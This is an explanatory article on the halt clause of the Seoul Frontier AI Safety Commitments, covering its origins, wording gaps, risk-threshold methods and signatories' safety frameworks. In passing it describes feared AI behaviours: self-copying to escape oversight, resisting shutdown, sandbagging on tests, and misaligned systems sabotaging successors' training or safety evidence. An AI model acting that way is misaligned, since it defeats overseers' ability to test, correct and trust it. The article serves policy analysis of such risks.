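# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments' pledge to halt when risks cannot be mitigated

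## What sixteen AI companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary undertakings by AI companies on how to handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI that had begun at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Sixteen companies signed up, each promising to decide in advance how much risk from a model would be too much. The fourth undertaking ends with the most demanding sentence in the text, the halt clause, which commits a company not to develop or deploy a model if it cannot keep the model's risks below the company's own limits.

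The UK government emphasised the companies' geographical spread in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Nine of the sixteen have their headquarters in the United States: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Naver and Samsung Electronics are South Korean, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere is Canadian, Mistral AI is French and Zhipu.ai is Chinese. Four more had joined by 7 February 2025, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service: NVIDIA and Magic from the United States, and MiniMax and 01.AI from China. That made twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. They did not include DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable model had just contributed to a fall in NVIDIA's share price.

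### The basic terms

Frontier AI means general-purpose models or systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones in existence. This includes the model behind a leading chatbot but not a chess program, however well it plays, because it can do only one thing. The threshold rises as AI improves, so a model that was at the frontier in May 2024 no longer qualifies. If a signatory falls far enough behind its rivals, the commitments may no longer cover anything it makes.

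The signatories did not define a severe risk. The ministers who met in Seoul the following day came closest to a definition, giving two examples in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). One is a model that meaningfully helps a terrorist group or other non-state actor with chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that escapes human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission.

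A threshold is the point at which a company would consider such a risk intolerable without adequate mitigations. Companies may state a threshold as an estimate of risk, but the early frameworks mostly used capability thresholds, which are defined by something dangerous that a model can do. For example, the third safety level in Anthropic's 2023 policy, summarized in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, begins where a model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or textbook. Capability thresholds are attractive because companies can test for capabilities. But a month after the summit, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) pointed out that it is unclear whether these thresholds keep the risk itself at an acceptable level.

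A mitigation is any measure that lowers risk. For example, a company can train a model to refuse questions about growing pathogens, or guard the model's weights, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run it. Residual risk is the risk that remains after mitigation, such as the chance that a persistent user talks the model out of its refusals. The halt clause depends on residual risk, so a company may release a model with an alarming capability if it judges its mitigations sufficient.

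### The eight paragraphs

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) is an archive copy of the full text. The text has eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes. Five of them fall under the first outcome, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively.

Under paragraph I, companies assess a model's risks throughout its life, always before deployment and "as appropriate" before and during training. Under paragraph II, they set the thresholds, monitor how close each model is to crossing one, explain how they chose the thresholds and give concrete examples of intolerable situations. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Under paragraph III, they undertake to explain which mitigations will keep risks within the thresholds.

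Paragraph IV requires companies to have explicit processes ready in case a model reaches a threshold anyway. They may continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the residual risk would stay below the threshold. The halt clause commits them, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. In Paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in all of this, including better ways to measure risk.

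The second outcome, accountability, has only paragraph VI, which covers internal governance, meaning who is responsible for what and with what resources. The third is transparency. In paragraph VII, companies agree to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors such as their home governments. Paragraph VIII obliges them to explain "how, if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the models, the safety framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company could satisfy this paragraph by reporting that outsiders take no part.

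Two sentences in the preamble matter as much as anything in the numbered paragraphs. The first required each company to publish a safety framework, a document on how it assesses and manages severe risks, by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had published none. The second says that companies' approaches to the three outcomes "may evolve" because the science is still developing, and that companies are to explain any changes in public updates. It refers to the approaches in all eight paragraphs and makes no exception for paragraph IV, so on a plain reading a signatory may revise even its approach to halting, as long as it does so openly.

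### Where the idea came from

The idea of a conditional halt had been public for only eight months. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and was then called ARC Evals, had been consulting with others on what it called responsible scaling policies. In such a policy, a developer states which capabilities it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop scaling up until those protections improve. Anthropic published one on 19 September 2023. A week later METR made the general case for them in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), crediting the researcher Paul Christiano with much of the design.

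METR's worked example was a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through making a biological weapon. Its developer would need to ensure that users could not get this help and that nobody could steal the weights. If it could not ensure that users were denied this help, it would have to keep the model out of use, even by its own staff. If it could not rule out theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no more models of that kind until its security was good enough. A promise about deployment alone would fall short because the weights could be stolen before the model was released.

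METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation. It also foresaw that careful companies might stop while careless ones continued, so it suggested an exception, now often called a competitor clause. In some scenarios, a developer that had exhausted other means of preventing the danger from its rivals might continue scaling. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Seoul text contains no such clause.

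Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its models' capabilities outran its safety procedures. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the three and found that each included conditions for halting development and deployment if mitigations fell short. The halt clause restated, in public and to governments, what these three companies had already written down, but it was new for most of the other thirteen.

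Days before the Bletchley summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a "potential menu" of practices that it was careful not to present as policy. Much of the Seoul text is recognisable in it, including risk thresholds set in advance, mitigations tied to each threshold and a reassessment of the remaining risk. It also includes a milder form of the halt, in which companies would prepare to pause training or reduce access to a model if it reached a threshold before the agreed mitigations were in place, and might warn customers that this could happen.

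Between October 2023 and May 2024, that preparation to pause became a commitment not to proceed, but the standard for thresholds weakened. The 2023 paper recommended observations so specific that several people with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. Under the Seoul text, it only "should be possible to assess" whether a company's threshold has been breached, and the text doesn't specify who does the assessing.

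### How people received it

Most of the reaction on record from that day comes from the British press release and is, unsurprisingly, favorable. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' commitment to halt models that present extreme risks until they can make them safe. He added that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Beth Barnes, METR's founder, was excited that so many parties had agreed to set "red lines". Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, thought the commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

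The company executives quoted in the same release were vaguer, and none of them mentioned the promise to stop. They praised best practice, transparency and international cooperation, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI was "particularly glad" about the emphasis on refining approaches as the science develops.

Journalists were quicker to ask what would happen if a company broke its word. The Next Web (2024) explained that "voluntarily" meant without enforcement. Computer Weekly, in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, noted that four major developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but that by late April 2024, according to Politico, three had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access. The magazine asked the responsible British ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments. The ministry replied that the Seoul agreements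 "speak for themselves".

### The governments' separate promise

Governments made separate promises in Seoul. The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed a general declaration on 21 May. A ministerial statement from 27 countries and the EU followed on 22 May, and it is the one that addresses thresholds. China's representatives joined the discussions, but China is not among the 27, although the Chinese company Zhipu.ai had signed the companies' text the day before.

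The UK government, in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), presented the ministers' statement as an agreement to develop "shared risk thresholds". The statement's wording is looser. The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, with the "ambition" of having proposals ready before the Paris summit. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would work out together where risks become severe. Had the countries done so, they would have provided an outside standard for the companies' thresholds, which under paragraph II should align with relevant international agreements.

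The work did not get beyond discussion. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, ran a public consultation and an expert survey. On 7 February 2025 it and the UK's AI Safety Institute held a two-hour session near Paris, which the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* lists as an official side event of the summit. The OECD's write-up, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, helps explain why agreement was hard. American aviation regulators cap the probability of a catastrophic failure at one in a billion per flight-hour. Participants doubted that anyone could set such a figure for AI, because there is so little data on past incidents and people can put the systems to almost any use. Others objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The write-up ends with open questions, including what should happen when a model crosses a threshold.

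The main Paris summit did not take the matter further. Transformer's polemic *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* complained that the summit was supposed to build on Seoul's promises but "ignored them entirely". *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also noted that the programme included no follow-up from the companies that had promised frameworks by that date. The United States refused to sign the final statement, as did the United Kingdom, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

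Common thresholds were still only a proposal in July 2026, when *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argued that companies' own thresholds were often impossible to compare or audit. A company could therefore justify its speed of deployment while claiming to meet much the same safety commitments as its competitors. In September, more than twenty national leaders urged mandatory testing and shared incident reporting, and raised the possibility of a UN-backed institution (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

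On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. It lists the Seoul commitments among its foundations, and its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The developers among them also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training. The declaration sets no thresholds, and *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Five of the twenty Seoul signatories signed it: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not, and neither did the governments of the United States and South Korea.

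## What the promise to halt requires

Paragraphs II to IV of the Seoul commitments fit together as a decision rule. A company starts with a threshold, an estimate of the risk its model would pose without safeguards, and the mitigations it could apply. The answer is to proceed, to mitigate further or to halt. Call the threshold T. Let M stand for every combination of mitigations open to the company, including none at all, and R(m) for the residual risk under a given combination m. The halt clause then amounts to this:

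$$\text{halt if } \min_{m \in M} R(m) \geq T$$

The pledge requires a company to halt if no combination of safeguards would bring a model's risk below the threshold. If some combination would, the company may go ahead with those safeguards in place. A model whose risk starts below the threshold needs no further safeguards.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company sets T at a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model causes a catastrophe. Without safeguards the chance is 1 in 1,000, so the company has to cut the risk more than tenfold. If its best safeguards cut the risk fivefold, the remaining chance is 1 in 5,000, which is twice the threshold, and the company must halt. If they cut it twentyfold, the remaining chance is 1 in 20,000, and the company may proceed.

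Suppose a laxer company builds an equally dangerous model but has set T at 1 in 2,000. It may proceed with the fivefold safeguards and still keep the same promise. How much the halt clause requires therefore depends mostly on T, which each company picks for itself.

The rule also applies to each risk separately. If a model has three unrelated ways of causing a catastrophe, each with a 1 in 12,000 chance per year, it stays under three separate thresholds of 1 in 10,000, although the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 1 in 4,000. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that company frameworks tend to assess risks individually and often don't explain how to combine them. The American space industry also once had separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast, but later switched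 to a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together.

Real estimates of risk before and after mitigation exist for biological weapons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza, and fell back to 0.4% with safeguards. In that scenario, AI adds roughly 0.95 percentage points to the baseline without safeguards and 0.1 with them. Safeguards therefore cut the added risk by a factor of nine or ten, but about 1 in 1,000 a year remains, and both invented companies would have to halt.

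The safeguards in that study included protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and a law requiring DNA-synthesis firms to screen their customers and orders. No AI company can enact such a law. The Seoul text does not specify whether a company may count defences that other people provide, and many more models would pass if it may.

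### What the wording leaves open

The halt clause applies if mitigations "cannot be applied", which is narrower than "have not yet been applied". If a company has designed safeguards that will take six months to build, the clause, read narrowly, does not apply, because the company will eventually be able to use them. The preceding sentence is stricter, as it says companies are to continue only if they assess that residual risks "would stay below the thresholds". The word "would" still leaves room for a forecast, so a company might keep training for those six months if it expects the safeguards to be ready by release, but it would have to stop immediately if only working safeguards count.

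The UK government's press release paraphrased the condition as mitigations that "cannot keep risks below the thresholds". Under that wording, the condition depends only on whether safeguards work, and no longer on whether a company can apply them. Neither version makes an exception for cost. A company can still apply a safeguard that would ruin its product, so read literally, the commitment means it must either apply the safeguard or stop.

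"Develop" is harder to interpret. Taken literally, a ban on developing the model would block the safety work needed to end the halt, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is further training, and engineers have to run the model to test the refusals. A sensible reading must therefore exempt safety work. Whether the ban covers ordinary training depends partly on when the company assesses the risk. Paragraph I requires assessment during training only "as appropriate", and a company that makes no assessment then will have no estimate to compare with T. The clause also concerns "a model or system", so halting one model does not clearly rule out starting on its successor. METR's 2023 proposal did rule that out for a developer with inadequate security.

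Internal use falls between developing and deploying. Paragraph III lists security for unreleased model weights among the mitigations, so the drafters evidently thought a model could be dangerous before anyone outside the company had access to it. But if "deploy" means release to customers, a company could use a model above its threshold for its own research without breaking the pledge. Ziosi and colleagues point out that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make decisions about internal use than about public releases.

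The text sets no duration for a halt, but the rule implies that it lasts until R(m) falls below T for some combination of safeguards. Either better safeguards or a higher T would achieve this. The stricter company in the example could end its halt by raising its threshold to 1 in 2,000 without changing the model, and the preamble would allow this if the company published its reasons.

A competitor's actions could also cause a halt to lapse. Many developers now measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be human performance, the company's own previous model, or rivals' models. If it is rivals' models, a dangerous model adds very little risk once a rival has released one just as dangerous. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk climbs while each increase looks small.

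A halt is useful for an open-weight model only before release, because the developer cannot recall copies of the weights once people have downloaded them. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can still withdraw it after release.

The companies themselves decide whether the condition has been met ("only if they assess"). They are to consider results from outside evaluators "as appropriate". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* calls the halt clause a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. That fairly describes the clause's purpose, but it leaves the decision to the companies under that pressure.

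The most consequential gap concerns risk that nobody can measure. Under the "only if" sentence of paragraph IV, a company that cannot assess the residual risk has to stop. The halt clause applies only if mitigations cannot keep the risk down, which a company without a usable estimate cannot establish, so on its own the clause would let the company carry on. A company that honours both sentences stops, but the "only if" sentence, though stricter, just describes a process that companies promise to write down, whereas the halt clause is a direct commitment.

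### Three ways to define a threshold

T is a probability in the formula, but companies may also use capability thresholds. AGORA's copy of the text also allows thresholds based on implemented safeguards, deployment contexts or other risk factors.

With a threshold based on estimated risk, the rule works as in the example. A capability threshold fits less well because refusals make a dangerous capability harder to reach but don't remove it, so residual risk and the threshold are not directly comparable. Companies address this by specifying which safeguards must be in place if a model has a given capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such if-then commitments as a key part of company frameworks. A company first tests the model's capabilities. After mitigation, it analyses the residual risk or writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the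 system is safe enough for a particular use. Under an if-then commitment, a company halts if the model has the capability and the required safeguards are missing. Having those safeguards in place does not establish that they reduce the risk enough.

A company can also define the threshold by how well its safeguards hold up. It might treat the risk from a capable model as intolerable as long as outside testers can break the model's refusals within a day. This is easy to check, but it doesn't measure how much harm would follow when the refusals fail.

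### The argument for estimating risk

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) propose using risk estimates to set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model of the pathways from a capability to actual harm. Using this model, it would set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would become unacceptable, and require the safeguards that would bring the risk back down. For day-to-day decisions, the company would rely mainly on capability tests, which are more dependable than risk estimates.

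One advantage is that the calculation includes likelihood. According to the paper, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and paid less attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for instance when the people who might misuse a model have no access to it. Estimates in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also let a company hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard. A company that fixes its tolerance in advance will also find it harder to decide afterward that whatever it found is acceptable.

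GovAI has since tried to make part of the connection between capability tests and risk. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases, expert judgement and base rates to turn test results into a yearly probability that a lone attacker causes an epidemic.

The closest parallel in another industry is American nuclear regulation, where officials use overall safety goals to decide which specific requirements power plants must meet. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The Seoul rule has no middle band, so a company whose risk is just below its threshold has no duty to reduce it further.

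Regulators usually set the limits in these industries, but they disagree. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The fivefold gap between the two invented companies is small by comparison. Koessler and her co-authors still think regulators should set the limit, because the public bears the harm and companies have an interest in a lenient limit.

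### How unreliable the estimates are

The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* concedes. There are few past incidents to learn from, which also troubled participants in the OECD's 2025 session, and the events that matter most are rare and extreme. The necessary information is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A numerical threshold gives companies a reason to estimate low, and the process involves enough judgement for a company to arrive at the number it wants. One remedy is to have different assessors judge how much a model helps an attacker with each step of a biological attack, from planning the weapon and obtaining the ingredients to producing it in quantity, formulating it and releasing it.

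A later experiment gives some idea of how large such forecasting errors can be. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some novices had AI models from mid-2025 and others had only the internet. The median forecast was that 27% of those with AI would complete the three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, with a median of 40%.

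The same people estimated the total risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. If estimates of a model's own contribution were that uncertain, they could not settle the example, because both companies' thresholds fall within that range. Better evidence can reduce the uncertainty, since the range narrowed considerably after participants saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts.

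Experts have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Because risk estimates are unreliable, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions, not determine them. A company might keep a capability threshold even if its risk estimates count against it, because the capability is very useful or because the company distrusts the estimates. They allow that capability thresholds might also only inform decisions. This is reasonable advice for handling unreliable estimates, but it is hard to reconcile with the halt clause, which leaves no room for other considerations once the risk is above the risk threshold.

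### Leaving a margin

Another response to uncertainty is to stop earlier. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) argues for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It would set the limit where a model substantially increases a risk, before the increase becomes severe. For open-weight models, it suggests a threshold around halfway to the level of a human expert.

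In the example, a threefold margin would require a residual risk below 1 in 30,000, so the twentyfold safeguards would no longer be enough. A company can get a similar effect by comparing T with the top of its uncertainty range instead of the middle. If the range overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues want the company to run larger tests before concluding that the risk is low enough. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin, but company frameworks often lack one, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

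A more radical suggestion is that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can often get around them. The company would then compare T with the unmitigated risk, and would have to halt the model in the example, at 1 in 1,000, however good its safeguards were. This goes well beyond the Seoul commitments, which base the decision on residual risk. However, Raman and colleagues do not want every threshold to trigger a halt. They think restrictions on certain uses may be more suitable for misinformation, for example.

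Raman and colleagues also disagree with Koessler and her GovAI co-authors about benefits, holding that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk. Koessler and her co-authors would always consider benefits when setting the limit, so a more useful technology could have a higher one. The Seoul text requires companies to explain how they chose their thresholds but does not specify which approach to use.

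### The state of the method in 2026

Two years after Seoul, researchers still had no agreed way to calculate R(m). *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and finds no consensus on what the state of the art is.

A risk model covers a limited number of scenarios, so many current methods may produce only a lower bound on the total risk. If that bound is above the risk threshold T, the company has good reason to halt, because the true risk is at least that high. If it is below T, the missing scenarios could still push the total above T, so the company needs an upper bound to justify proceeding, which is much harder to get.

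Jackson and colleagues compare two main proposals. One breaks an attack into steps, has experts estimate how much AI helps with each, and combines their estimates into a range of expected damage. The other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable's probability depends on the variables leading to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) develops this second approach for cyberattacks, to produce thresholds that could trigger a pause in deployment.

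The network can represent links between steps, which simpler models often ignore. An AI that writes good malware is probably also good at hiding it, so treating the steps as independent can badly understate the danger. If an attack has five steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, the attacker's overall chance is 1 in 100,000 if the steps are independent, but 1 in 10 in the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together. But networks need many more estimates, and when there is little data, the extra detail can make the result look more precise than it is.

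Neither approach has a record of correct predictions. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but the AI catastrophes these models describe have not happened, and the halt clause is meant to prevent them. The workshop paper proposes testing the parts that researchers can observe. For example, a risk model that assumed a quarter of novices could complete the core laboratory tasks with mid-2025 AI would have failed such a test, because only 5.2% did.

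## The thresholds each company set

Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, and the count was still twelve nine months later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul commitments, though Google DeepMind (2024) announced its first version only four days earlier, on 17 May 2024. Magic and Naver published later in 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA followed in early 2025, most of them within days of the Paris summit, when the frameworks were due.

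In the December 2025 edition of its comparison, METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks, so fewer than half of the signatories had set one. The nine include the frameworks from Meta and xAI, whose thresholds work differently from the others. Meta starts from a catastrophe and works back to the model, and xAI sets numerical limits on how its models behave.

The table shows the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's, and the versions of the others that METR compared in December 2025. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

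| Company | Document and date | Risks covered | Kind of threshold | Strictest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Capability | Critical |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | Capability or usage | Automated research in key domains |
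| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1, April 2026 | CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment | Capability | Critical capability level |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework, February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Capability | Critical |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework, February 2025 | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Capability | Critical Capability Threshold |
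| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework, February 2025 | Biological threats, cyberattacks | Capability | A beginner could develop a biological weapon, or the model helps design a worse one |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, February 2025 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Outcome | Critical: the model uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Malicious use, loss of control | Numerical | Under 1 in 20 restricted queries answered; dishonesty under 1 in 2 |
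| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy, July 2024 | Cyberattacks, AI research, self-replication, biological weapons | Numerical trigger, then capability | Illustrative levels for each risk |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework, 2024 | Loss of control, misuse | No capability threshold | None |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, February 2025 | Malicious use, harmful outputs | No capability threshold | None |
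| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment, early 2025 | Cyberattacks, CBRN, persuasion, large-scale discrimination | No capability threshold | None |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | General AI governance | None | None |
| Samsung | On-device AI Safety Framework | AI that runs on its devices | None for severe risks | None |
| 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | Nothing published by December 2025 | – | – | – |

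### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three kinds of capability OpenAI tracks. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and Critical if it opens up an unprecedented new route. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

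In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it gives meaningful help in creating a known threat to novices, defined as anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. The baseline is what the same person could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, so help that a search engine could have provided then does not count.

A model is Critical in biology if an expert could use it to develop a highly dangerous new threat, such as one comparable to a novel agent in the class that American health authorities reserve for the worst pathogens, which spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. A model is also Critical if, once connected to laboratory tools and equipment, it could complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human involvement.

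In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from operating on a larger scale. It could do this by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

A model with access to tools meets OpenAI's Critical threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't know about. It must do this without human help, for flaws of every severity, in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. A model also meets the threshold if, given only a broad goal, it can devise a novel strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that Astra is the first model it has rated Critical.

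The third category is AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's research as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by a research agent with superhuman ability or by an advance like that from its o1 model to o3 taking a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, at a pace the company can sustain for several months.

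OpenAI explains in unusual detail why it tracks these three categories. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Capabilities that fail one of these criteria may go on a second list for further research. That list includes a model copying itself and resisting shutdown, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests), and help with nuclear or radiological weapons. OpenAI has removed persuasion from the framework and handles it through its usage rules and misuse investigations, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

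Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI's thresholds cover only specific dangers that someone has already named and can measure. The objection is strongest against the measurability test. OpenAI sets no threshold for a dangerous capability if nobody has found a good way to test for it, but the lack of a test is hardly a reason to worry less. OpenAI does plan responses to some of the capabilities on its research list. For instance, if it finds a model sandbagging, it will either find a test that overcomes this or assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

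These definitions may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI was revising the framework. Two weeks later, the company was still using the existing Critical threshold to rate Astra. In late September, it was also working on a framework for the safety documentation it thinks developers should have to produce before continuing a frontier training run, according to its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

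### Anthropic before and after February 2026

Anthropic has revised its thresholds more often than any other signatory. Before 2026, it set them in pairs, a lower and a higher one. Under version 2.2 (May 2025), the last version of the old policy, a model reached the lower weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. It reached the higher one if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state that already had expert teams. For AI research, the lower threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level work, and the higher one was the ability to dramatically accelerate the rate at which AI systems scale up.

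Under Anthropic's earlier policy, each threshold came with required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says these were meant to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, arguing that one developer cannot keep the whole industry's risk down. Thresholds now mark the points at which every frontier developer should be able to make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic lists its own plans alongside these recommendations but does not promise to follow them unilaterally.

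Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It is the fourth revision since the rewrite. The first of its four thresholds closely resembles the old lower weapons threshold, but it covers only chemical and biological weapons and requires a serious potential for catastrophic damage.

The second threshold concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it by replacing the rare human expertise that is now the main obstacle to making them. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, which would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The model crosses the threshold if it lets that team do everything from designing an agent to spreading it, and the weapon could cause a disaster at least on the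 scale of COVID-19.

The third threshold concerns misaligned systems, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. People must rely heavily on the systems and give them extensive access to sensitive assets, and the systems must have some ability to act independently and covertly. They must also be plausibly able to commit sabotage that would make a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic thinks this threshold applies first to models used inside AI companies, which could tamper with the training of their successors or with the evidence about their own safety.

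None of the four thresholds is for cyberattacks, although METR had listed cyber operations among the risks the old policy covered.

The fourth threshold is for automated research. In principle it covers fields such as energy, robotics and weapons development, but Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automation.

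Anthropic defines a dramatic acceleration as progress that it observes or expects to be twice as fast as normal, so that two years of progress fit into one. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies the effective scale of AI training by 9. At twice the rate, the scale would grow by a factor of 81 (9 × 9) in a year. This threshold is much higher than doubling the productivity of researchers, because twice the research effort does not necessarily yield twice the progress.

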